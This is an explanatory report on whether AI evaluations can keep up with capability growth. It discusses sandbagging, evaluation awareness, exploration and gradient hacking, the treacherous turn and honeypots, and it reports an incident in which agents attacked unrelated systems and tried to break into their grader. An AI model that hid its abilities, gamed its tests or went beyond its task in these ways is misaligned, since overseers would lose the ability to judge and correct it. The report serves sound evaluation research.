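# Can Human Evaluation Keep Pace with AI Capabilities?

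## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

AI companies evaluate their models, and several governments now run institutes that evaluate them too. An evaluation is a planned test or investigation of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It might be an exam with thousands of questions, a programming job in a simulated office, or an exercise in which specialists try to get the model's help with a weapon. Companies and governments rely on the results when they decide whether to train a model further, let staff use it, or release it to the public.

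Some researchers, and lately the head of one of the leading companies, fear that this arrangement will fail as models improve, because AI abilities could grow faster than people's means of testing them. Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. AI abilities grow quickly.
2. Tests take time to build and run, and they show only what a model displays.
3. A capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.
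4. Decisions about training, internal use and release cannot wait for better tests.

If all four hold, people may not be able to judge a model's real abilities and intentions before they have to act.

If premises 1, 2 and 4 all hold, evaluators will get their answers late even if the model hides nothing, so doubting that models scheme doesn't remove this problem. Premise 3 implies that the answers will be wrong, which would be a problem even if progress were slow and evaluators had years to work.

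### Support for the premises

One common measure of the speed of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, put it at just over two hours for the best systems on software tasks. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 25 minutes, but it had been doubling roughly every seven months. These figures rest on evidence from before December 2025 and are already old. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has both a close view of AI progress and a commercial stake in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the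 next generation of AI. The extreme version of that loop is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater ability within months or less. Experts disagree about whether to expect anything like this.

*The Evals Gap* (2024), an essay by the AI safety testing organisation Apollo Research, says that building one good suite of tests for advanced models can take a small research team several months of full-time work. It adds that running the tests is often only about a tenth of the total effort. The essay gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems taken from real software projects, which many people used as a stand-in for a model's ability to speed up AI research. A significant number of the problems turned out to be underspecified or impossible to solve, so even a perfect programmer would have lost marks. Repairing the set meant hiring many skilled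 engineers to check each problem by hand.

Better models also give evaluators more to test. GPT-4 has far more uses than GPT-2 had, and evaluators might need to cover each one. A question-and-answer quiz could once test most of what a language model did, but testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, requires a working environment.

Premise 3 concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has since conceded that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

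Premise 4, unlike the others, concerns what companies and governments choose to do. Apollo Research expected them to make high-stakes decisions with whatever tests existed at the time. Competition encourages this because a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Major laws take years, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month.

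But people can move a deadline they set, and Amodei proposes doing so. He wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up, and to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists more time for testing and evaluation among the benefits he expects. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation and a set of voluntary steps. If such plans worked, premise 4 would weaken even if no one invented a better test.

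### How an ordinary pre-release evaluation works

Companies usually start with a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could happen. If the harm is a cyberattack by someone with little training, the testers ask which steps that person could not manage alone, then look for tasks that show whether the model can supply them.

Some of those tasks come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a standard scoring method. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and make models easy to compare. Members of a red team instead act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the model, so they can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a fixed test. What they find depends a good deal on who they are, how many rounds they get and which tools the model may use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find weaknesses does not show that the risk is low.

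Throughout an evaluation, testers have to work at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking task with only a prompt may pass it when given a code editor and ten attempts.

The company then compares the results with thresholds in its own safety framework, a public document that lists which abilities call for which precautions. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. If a model crosses a threshold, the company may have to add safeguards, tighten security or hold the model back. The company usually summarizes the tests in a system card, a report it publishes on the model's abilities and safety tests.

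OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, is an example of this sequence. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its rules allowed the release of models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so it could release o1-preview. Apollo Research had tested the same model but struggled to turn its findings into firm advice, because there were few clear thresholds for what it was measuring and it could not be sure its tests had brought out everything the model could do.

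Outside evaluators test models mostly by agreement with the developers. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes voluntary testing arrangements between the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Developers still know far more than outside evaluators about how a model was trained and what went wrong during training. They also have internal models that are stronger than any on the market. A test just before release comes too late to inform the decision to let staff start using the model.

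### Capability and propensity

Evaluators study both capability and propensity, which are easy to confuse. A capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted, equipped and trained for the task. A propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. For example, a locksmith has the capability to open most of the front doors in town but tends not to open them.

A single clean success establishes that a model has a capability, provided it had not seen the answer in training. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a better prompt might have worked. No single observation can establish a propensity in this way. A thousand well-behaved conversations are evidence of how the model behaves in similar conversations, but little evidence of how it would behave in a rare situation or one that gives it an unusual opportunity.

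Propensity is the part of a model's "intentions" that people can observe. Misalignment means that a model has aims or habits its developers did not intend.

An incident from 2026 shows why it is useful to distinguish capability from propensity. According to Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that agents with the same propensities and greater capability could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. His forecast may be wrong, but it shows how a test can accurately measure limited capability and still leave out the agents' propensities, which people also need to know.

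### Four ways an evaluation can fail

An evaluation can leave people misinformed because the test is too easy, the elicitation is too weak, the model conceals something, or the answer comes too late. These failures can look alike from the outside, and evidence that would expose one may be useless for detecting another.

When a test is too easy, the problem is simple to spot because it is visible in the scores. By late 2025, leading models scored over 90% on a widely used set of undergraduate-level exams. Such a test is saturated, meaning that models already solve its hardest items, so it gives a lower bound on their ability but no upper bound. The obvious remedy is to use harder questions, for as long as somebody can write them.

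Weak elicitation produces a low score that looks like a real limit on the model's abilities. The error becomes apparent when someone else gets better results from the same model. Apollo Research compares the problem to jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get past a model's refusals: developers search hard for such tricks before a release, and users have typically found new ones within hours or days. Many recent models also perform better when they have more computing power to work through a problem, so a result obtained on a small computing budget may not hold on a large one. The relevant evidence is a comparison of the same model under different prompts, tools and computing budgets, including what users achieve with it after release.

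A model can also produce a low score, or a spotless record of behaviour, through concealment. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. In Kumari's account of Anthropic's risk report, a model might do this on human instructions or of its own accord, perhaps to improve its chances of being deployed. Putting more effort into prompts may not help if the model is working against the examiner. Researchers need cases where they already know the model's true ability, so that they can check whether a method recovers it. They can also compare how a model behaves when it takes a situation to be a test with how it behaves when it does not. White-box methods, which read or change a model's internal activity or weights, are another option because they do not depend on what the model chooses to show.

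A test can be flawless and still produce its result late. The relevant quantity is the assessment lag, the time from when a model has an ability to when evaluators know about it and can act. Test scores don't measure this lag. Calculating it requires the dates when the model could first do the task, when the evaluators found out, and when the company made its decision.

### From the "treacherous turn" to the "evaluation gap"

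The worry about concealment is the oldest part of the argument. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with aims unlike ours cooperates while it is weak, because cooperation serves those aims, and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. In that scenario, a dangerous system would behave well during testing. Bostrom was reasoning about hypothetical machines, and his point was not about a shortage of tests.

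In November 2024, Apollo Research described an "evals gap" between the number and quality of tests that serious safety claims would require and what exists. People across the field told its staff that existing tests amounted to spot checks, though Apollo acknowledged that it was reporting an impression from conversations and had not run a systematic survey. In an early 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, similarly described capability evaluations as "not on track" for the role people expected of them.

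Bengio and colleagues used the term "evaluation gap" in a different sense in February 2026. They meant that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, which could be true even if there were plenty of tests. In one of their examples, language models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

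The difference affects the remedy. Apollo Research holds that more resources, people and time can solve the shortage, and asks for money to build tests as well as run them. That is plausible for missing tests, but less obviously true of another problem in the same essay, that nobody has a principled way to establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Solving that problem takes a theory, which more resources may not produce. Poor prediction calls for monitoring models in use, and the OECD post accordingly recommends testing throughout a system's life.

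The fear behind the four premises is that models have abilities that go unseen, but some of the evidence for poor prediction shows the opposite error, in which models seem more able than they are. Many benchmark scores are too high because the questions leaked into the training data or a multiple-choice format allowed shortcuts. In one study, an agent wrote code that ran but needed considerable human repair before a real project could use it. Such errors are a nuisance for buyers and damage trust in tests generally. In the rest of this text, "evaluation gap" means the difference between what available tests show and what people need to know about a model's behaviour in use, whether tests are missing or misleading.

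### What the argument does not claim

The premises do not include the claim that today's models are hiding dangerous abilities. Models have sandbagged in experiments, but Bengio and colleagues caution that deceptive behaviour in the laboratory may not carry over to ordinary use. On evidence up to late 2025, they judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. That judgement is less reassuring after a year of fast progress, but the progress is not evidence that models are concealing abilities.

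Evaluation can still be useful if the argument is right. During 2025, several developers tested new models for biological and chemical risks and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Inconclusive results are most dangerous where developers habitually treat them as permission to proceed.

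## Theory: what a test can and cannot prove

One break-in shows that a model can break into a computer. To show that it can't, a tester would have to rule out every prompt, tool and training method that might have let it succeed, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue against relying on evaluations, largely because evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. When a model finds a security flaw, or manipulates someone in a controlled experiment, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. But they can't establish a level that the model cannot exceed, Barnett and Thiergart argue, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluation has brought out everything a model can do.

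Their best example comes from hacking. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime later gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around it, and the model exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

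Even a lower bound on a model's ability may not apply beyond the kind of questions tested. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but the problems real attackers face don't come from it.

Barnett and Thiergart call the lack of upper bounds a fundamental limitation that more thorough testing cannot remove. The hacking example shows only that the first testers elicited the model's abilities poorly and that better scaffolding produced a more accurate figure for the same model. Engineers can set load limits for bridges without testing every load because they have a theory of how bridges fail and they leave a safety margin. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models, so the practical question is how far testing effort and a safety margin can make up for its absence.

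### What a good upper bound would need

If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at getting dangerous work out of it, and don't have to find everything it can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the hypothetical example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team has more people and probably more skill, and it can read the same published tricks. If it can't get the model to help with an attack, the terrorists probably can't either.

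Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, but they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important lines of attack. The reasoning also fails if the attacker is a state with more resources than the evaluators, or if someone steals the model's weights and can take their time modifying them. Evaluators can only look for dangers they have thought of, and a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no human has considered.

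An AI acting on its own is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human managed to elicit. Evaluators here rely on fine-tuning, which is further training on the task being tested. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines an argument that an AI system lacks dangerous cyber abilities, using fine-tuning as part of the evidence that testers elicited the system's abilities well enough. It also warns that fine-tuning can fail, for instance when the training examples show a method that doesn't suit the model, and suggests setting conservative thresholds to allow for this.

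A safety margin is the amount of further progress that can occur after a test before the danger being tested for could be present. This progress includes better prompts and tools, which let people do more with an unchanged model. One way to build in a margin is to set a conservative threshold. If a model would become dangerous at 50% success on some set of attacks, a company might decide to act at 20%. The right threshold is hard to choose. GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score rose fourteenfold when someone built better scaffolding, so a margin that allowed for a doubling would have been far too small.

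Google DeepMind has published one of the more careful attempts at an upper bound, a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic grasp of its own situation to cause such harm, and test results indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

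*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. For each claim, they asked how much more likely the test results were if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. An upper bound on an ability is also only reassuring if the harm depends on that ability, and the reviewers doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything.

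The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to guard against the developer's bias, and they had little contact with DeepMind, so their verdict may be somewhat harsh. But friendlier reviewers would still have had to generalize from a handful of designed tasks to everything the model might do inside a large company.

### Tests that rely on the model's cooperation

In most evaluations, testers give the model a task and see how well it does. The result shows what the model can do only if the model tries. To treat a failure as evidence that the model can't do the task, testers therefore need a separate reason to think it was trying, and more tests of the same kind can't give them one.

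Evaluators can rely less on trust if they train the model on the task before measuring it. They can adjust its weights until it imitates good examples, or let it attempt the task and reward the attempts that work. A model that holds back does worse in training, so the training should weaken whatever made it hold back. Fine-tuning has recovered hidden abilities from models that researchers built to conceal them. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) used it as the standard for measuring a newer technique in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*.

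Training reveals a hidden ability only if the model is penalized for holding back, and only if there is enough training for the penalty to change its behavior. When testers reward successful attempts, a model can avoid the penalty by never making one, a strategy known as exploration hacking. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could rent servers and train other models on them. If it never succeeds during training, they have nothing to reward. They could first train it on human examples, but testers often choose rewards because they can't produce good examples.

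A model can't escape that way when it is trained on examples, because the examples already contain the right actions. According to Redwood Research, Evan Hubinger's essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* gives gradient hacking as the main reason this training might still fail. In gradient hacking, a model interferes with the way training changes it. For example, it might resolve to fail badly whenever it notices that its goals have changed. Changing its goals would then worsen its score, so training would tend to preserve them. A model would need a detailed understanding of its own workings to do this, and nobody knows whether such strategies would work.

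Redwood Research worries more about what it calls boring failures. The best human example may be worse than what the model can do with its own methods. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so an agent that copied human habits might do worse than one that kept its own. Human examples are also expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Training can also miss the task on which the model holds back. Suppose a company has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back only on colluding with other AIs, and that task is in the test half, the model is never trained on it. A model might even recognise which text it wrote itself, and so imitate the human examples faithfully in training but underperform when it produces its own answers.

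These failures resemble the limit Barnett and Thiergart describe in discussing superhuman abilities. Nobody can write training examples of a type of attack that no human has discovered.

The outlook is better where people can check results. Joe Carlsmith's post *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* proposes that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model that isn't wildly superhuman to do any task it is capable of, provided people can check whether it has done it. In an example he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman, a computer is set up so that only a successful hacker could make a blue banana appear on the screen. Even if you don't know how to hack the computer, you can reward the model for the banana without understanding how it got there. Redwood Research says in *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* that it is highly uncertain about how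 hard sandbagging is to prevent. It expects training to work easily in some domains and sees little hope in others. Hacking looks like one of the easier domains, since a computer can check the outcome. Hiding messages in ordinary text may be one of the harder ones, because there are so many ways to do it and humans may not guess which of them a particular model is good at.

All of this applies to capability. Training doesn't help in the same way with propensity, because training a model to do a task reveals little about whether it would have chosen to do it. Testers can set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model could apparently do harm unseen. They learn something important if the model attempts the harm, but if it doesn't, it may be well-behaved or it may have recognised the trap. Unless testers can read a model's internal activity, they have to judge its "intentions" with tests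 it can game. This makes premise 3 considerably harder to answer for propensities than for capabilities.

### How much a failed test should reassure people

A simple calculation shows how much it matters that a model might hide an ability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Suppose also that a model that has the ability and doesn't hide it still fails the test 10% of the time, through bad luck or a poor prompt, and that a model without the ability always fails.

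Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the dangerous ability, and 10 of those would fail the test. All 900 models without it would fail too. Only 10 of the 910 failures would come from models with the ability, so a single failed test usefully lowers the probability that a model has it from 10% to about 1.1%.

Now suppose a capable model has an even chance of hiding the ability. Of the 100 dangerous models, 50 fail on purpose and 5 of the rest fail by accident. The probability that a model that fails is dangerous is then 55 in 955, or about 5.8%. If capable models always hide the ability, all 1,000 models fail and the probability stays at 10%.

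In general, if p is the starting probability that a model has the ability and f is the chance that a capable model fails the test for any reason, the probability that the model has the ability after a failure is pf / (pf + 1 − p). Repeating the test can reduce accidental failures but does little about deliberate ones. The table assumes that accidents are independent and that a model that hides the ability does so every time.

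| Chance that a capable model hides the ability | Probability of the ability after one failed test | After ten failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, nine more failed tests add half a percentage point. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why in general terms. If a model settles on one strategy when it infers that it is being tested, all its answers follow from that choice, so they can't reveal more information than the choice itself does, no matter how many questions are asked.

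A pass has a much larger effect. Suppose models without the ability pass 1% of the time, by luck or because the answers leaked. If nobody is hiding anything, 90 capable models pass along with 9 that lack the ability, so a pass raises the probability that a model has the ability from 10% to about 91%. A second, independent pass would remove nearly all of the remaining doubt.

These calculations depend on the 10% rate of honest failure, which evaluators usually don't know. Kaur recommends measuring it with a positive control, a reference model that certainly has the ability. If the test detects the ability in the reference model nine times out of ten, a new model's failure is evidence that it lacks the ability. Kaur writes that AI developers routinely build such reference models but almost none publish the resulting rate. But if the new model hides its ability and the reference model doesn't,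 the measured rate overstates how reliably the test would detect the ability in the new model.

Kaur's framework also shows why attack success is a poor guide to the value of a red team. If an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence that a model is acceptable as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark for a one-in-a-thousand harm. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than the single failure in the first case. The figures are illustrations, but they suggest that evaluators short of time would gain more from making their tests better at distinguishing dangerous models from acceptable ones than from adding questions.

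### Rare failures

Evaluators need a different calculation for a model that does harm only rarely. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes 3,000 tests without a failure is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so after 3,000 tests with no failures, evaluators can put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tests when none have failed.

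A failure rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. To lower that limit to one failure in 10 million uses, evaluators would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

This problem is worse for rarer harms. Kaur calculates that a model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of completing AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, without misbehaving. For a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, the chance is about 95%. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay would want 915 clean results to tell a harm rate of 1% from half that rate. Telling a rate of one in 10,000 from half that rate would take about 92,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are good enough for common harms but fall short by orders of magnitude for the rare, catastrophic harms that this report's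 argument mostly concerns.

The 0.1% bound also assumes that the 3,000 tests are independent. Test writers often write many variations of one template, and a model that handles one variation tends to handle the rest. With 25 variations per template and even a mild correlation between them, 3,000 tests may provide only about as much information as 900 independent ones.

A larger assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. Most of the users were not attackers, so this doesn't show how well the prompts resemble real attacks. But without some link between test and use, a clean test record puts no limit on failures in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives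 the example of a self-driving car whose makers rarely tested it in snow and whose owner lives where it always snows. If the condition that triggers a failure occurs in one test out of 100,000, 3,000 tests have about a 3% chance of including it. Srivastava's theorems concern worst-case models that behave perfectly until the trigger appears, and he does not claim that ordinary models are like that.

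Counting failures wastes some information, because a prompt that draws a refusal on the first try might draw a harmful answer on the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated p, the chance of a harmful answer, for each prompt in a small test set and converted it into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, this score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts and extended it to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

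The researchers tested their forecasts by asking Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the set sizes and models in that experiment, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates matter because they lead developers to think a model is safer than it is. The team also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt works reliably, since small chances add up over many tries.

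This partly solves the problem with clean records, because evaluators can see a danger growing before it has produced one failure. The longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues tested was by a factor of about 1,000, which would take 3,000 tests to 3 million uses, short of the 10 million in the example. The line might well hold further out, but checking would require generating millions or billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model.

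### When evaluators can't recognise a better answer

The calculations so far assume that evaluators can recognize a success. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, question this assumption with an idea from computer science. A coin toss is random enough for someone who only watches it, but someone with sensors and a fast enough computer could predict how the coin will land. Computer scientists therefore call a sequence pseudorandom relative to a particular observer, and Murty and colleagues likewise treat claims about a model's capabilities as relative to a particular evaluator.

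In Murty and colleagues' framework, a capability is an ideal source of acceptable answers. An evaluator questions either the model or the ideal source, without knowing which, and then accepts or rejects it. The evaluator can distinguish the two if the probabilities of accepting them differ by more than some small chosen amount. Otherwise, the model has the capability as far as this evaluator can tell, though a more skilled evaluator might still distinguish them. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, approach capability from philosophy, but Murty and colleagues offer a more practical lesson for readers of a test report, who have reason to check who did the testing and what they had to work with.

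Murty and colleagues conclude that when developers put more resources into models, evaluators need more resources too, including examples and computing power. This is close to the worry behind premise 2. But they left for later work any proof of how much more evaluators need. Evaluators may be able to keep up if testing a model ten times as capable takes twice the effort, but they will have serious trouble if it takes ten times the effort.

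The framework also assumes that somebody can supply acceptable answers. In many fields those answers come from human experts, and in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses chess to illustrate what happens when the model is better than the experts. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a computer's moves, and their grades would have ranked chess programs correctly for decades. By the late 1990s the method would have started to fail, because the moves that grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Ten years after that, the grades would have been meaningless. Nobody noticed a problem because chess programs can be ranked by the results of their games against each other.

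Most work has no such contest. When a model gets full marks on the hardest exam people take, examiners can't tell whether it is slightly better than the best humans or far better. Manheim makes an exception for mathematics, where people can check a proof they couldn't have found. The same goes for hacking, where people can see whether an attack worked. So his argument doesn't apply to some of the abilities that worry evaluators most. It applies more strongly to judgement, planning and advice, where the results may take years to show.

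When doctors' answers are the standard, a test can mark a model wrong for a correct answer, and later events expose only some of these errors. If a model detects a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, its score goes down. A year later some of those patients fall ill, and anyone who goes back to check will find that the model was right. Errors about treatment are harder to discover. If a model recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, so there will be no patients whose results could prove the model right.

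## Theory: how faster progress shortens the time for testing

The time evaluators have to test a model depends on how fast AI improves and how far ahead of the danger the test gives a warning. A simple formula relates these to the assessment lag.

Suppose ability doubles every D months, so that after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). If the assessment lag is L months, ability grows by 2^(L/D) before anyone can act. Suppose also that the test picks up a warning sign when ability would still have to grow m-fold to become dangerous, so that m expresses the safety margin as a number. Testing is then in time only if 2^(L/D) is less than m, which is the same as

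L < D × log2(m).

The term log2(m) is the number of doublings in the margin. A fourfold margin contains two doublings, so evaluators have two doubling times to find the warning sign and respond.

| Doubling time | Growth during a three-month lag | Longest tolerable lag with a twofold margin | Longest tolerable lag with a fourfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.35-fold | 7 months | 14 months |
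| 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 1.8 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |

Bengio and colleagues gave an older estimate of seven months for the doubling time of AI time horizons. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR measured 3.6 months. A hypothetical further halving would bring it to 1.8 months. If the doubling time halves and evaluators can't work any faster, they have to square their margin to stay in the same position, so a fourfold margin has to become sixteenfold.

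A three-month lag isn't especially pessimistic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged it plausible that models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier, had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The table is only an illustration, and the formula has two weak points. The first is that ability has no agreed scale, so both the doubling time and the meaning of a "fourfold margin" depend on what people measure. In 2024 Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. That is a doubling every 2.3 months, while time horizons took about seven months to double over much of the same period.

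The other is that danger may begin at a threshold. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and a model has to get every one right. A model that is 90% reliable at each step completes the attack about 12% of the time, and one that is 98% reliable completes it about 67% of the time. Evaluators who tracked only single steps would see a modest improvement, even though the model had gone from usually failing at the whole attack to usually completing it.

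### The gap that safety plans assume

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure that developers' safety plans seem to follow for models that don't exist yet. A developer chooses precursor capabilities, which ought to appear before the dangerous ones, and builds tasks that would reveal them. For example, a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. If a model succeeds at the tasks, the developer stops development until it has taken enough precautions. This works only if there is enough time and computing power between the precursor and the dangerous capability for evaluators to notice the precursor and halt development.

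Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can rigorously justify this assumption, because there is no method for predicting whether the gap exists or how large it is. A precursor and a dangerous ability might result from the same underlying improvement and appear together. A model might go from having few precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale. It might also reach the dangerous ability by a route that doesn't require the precursor, in which case the test would give no warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists sudden change with scale among the limitations.

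A good record of past forecasts would make the assumption easier to believe. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart found no such record, and they doubt there will be many generations of models to build one from before models become dangerous. They propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, defend them to outside experts, and halt development if the defence fails. In terms of the formula, a developer would have to state its m and justify it.

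The disclosure part of this proposal seems easy to defend, but the halting part is much more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that several of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so a strict regulator would have to stop most work on high-risk systems. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely sudden jumps are. The lack of proof that the gap exists is not evidence against it. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

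### Testing intervals in Anthropic's policy

The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy called for a sixfold buffer of effective compute between a tested model and the level of concern, and for new tests every three months. In its review a year later, the company admitted that its latest round of evaluations had finished three days late, though it thought the extra time had improved the elicitation. It had also found that the three-month interval led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In one domain the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic had no technique for predicting one with confidence.

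Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) therefore dropped the buffer and lengthened the interval. A model needed comprehensive testing if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last model tested this way, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in months because it could not measure their effect. Ideally, testing and the resulting decision would take about a month. If the testers couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it, which is a sensible default when results may come late.

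Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much time such rules leave for testing. Suppose a company combined the old sixfold buffer with the fourfold trigger, and all progress counted on one scale that grew 35-fold a year. If a model only just avoided showing a warning sign, a successor with four times the effective compute would follow about 4.7 months later. The remaining buffer would then be a factor of 1.5, which would last another 1.4 months, so a month of testing would just fit. If the pace of AI progress doubled, the remaining buffer would last about three weeks, which is too short for a month of testing.

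In the same 2024 document, Anthropic said it was adding a threshold for models that can speed up AI research partly because it was concerned about rapid advances "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks".

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new version makes such commitments only in certain competitive situations, and it no longer uses effective compute to trigger tests. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July instead requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also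 publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

A fourfold trigger comes round more often when progress is faster. At 35-fold growth a year it comes every 4.7 months, and if the pace of progress doubles, every 2.3 months. A calendar interval stays the same however fast models improve. If staff began using a model the day after one report's cut-off, the next report could be about seven months away. The 30-day rule should catch the most worrying cases, but the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, so the rule doesn't limit how long it takes to notice the problem.

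The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that three to six months is a long time when new models come out every two months. The delay limits what the public knows more than what Anthropic knows, since the company still assesses models when it releases them and its staff see the results first. But outsiders can't challenge a judgement they haven't seen, so the delay matters if the company's judgement is wrong.

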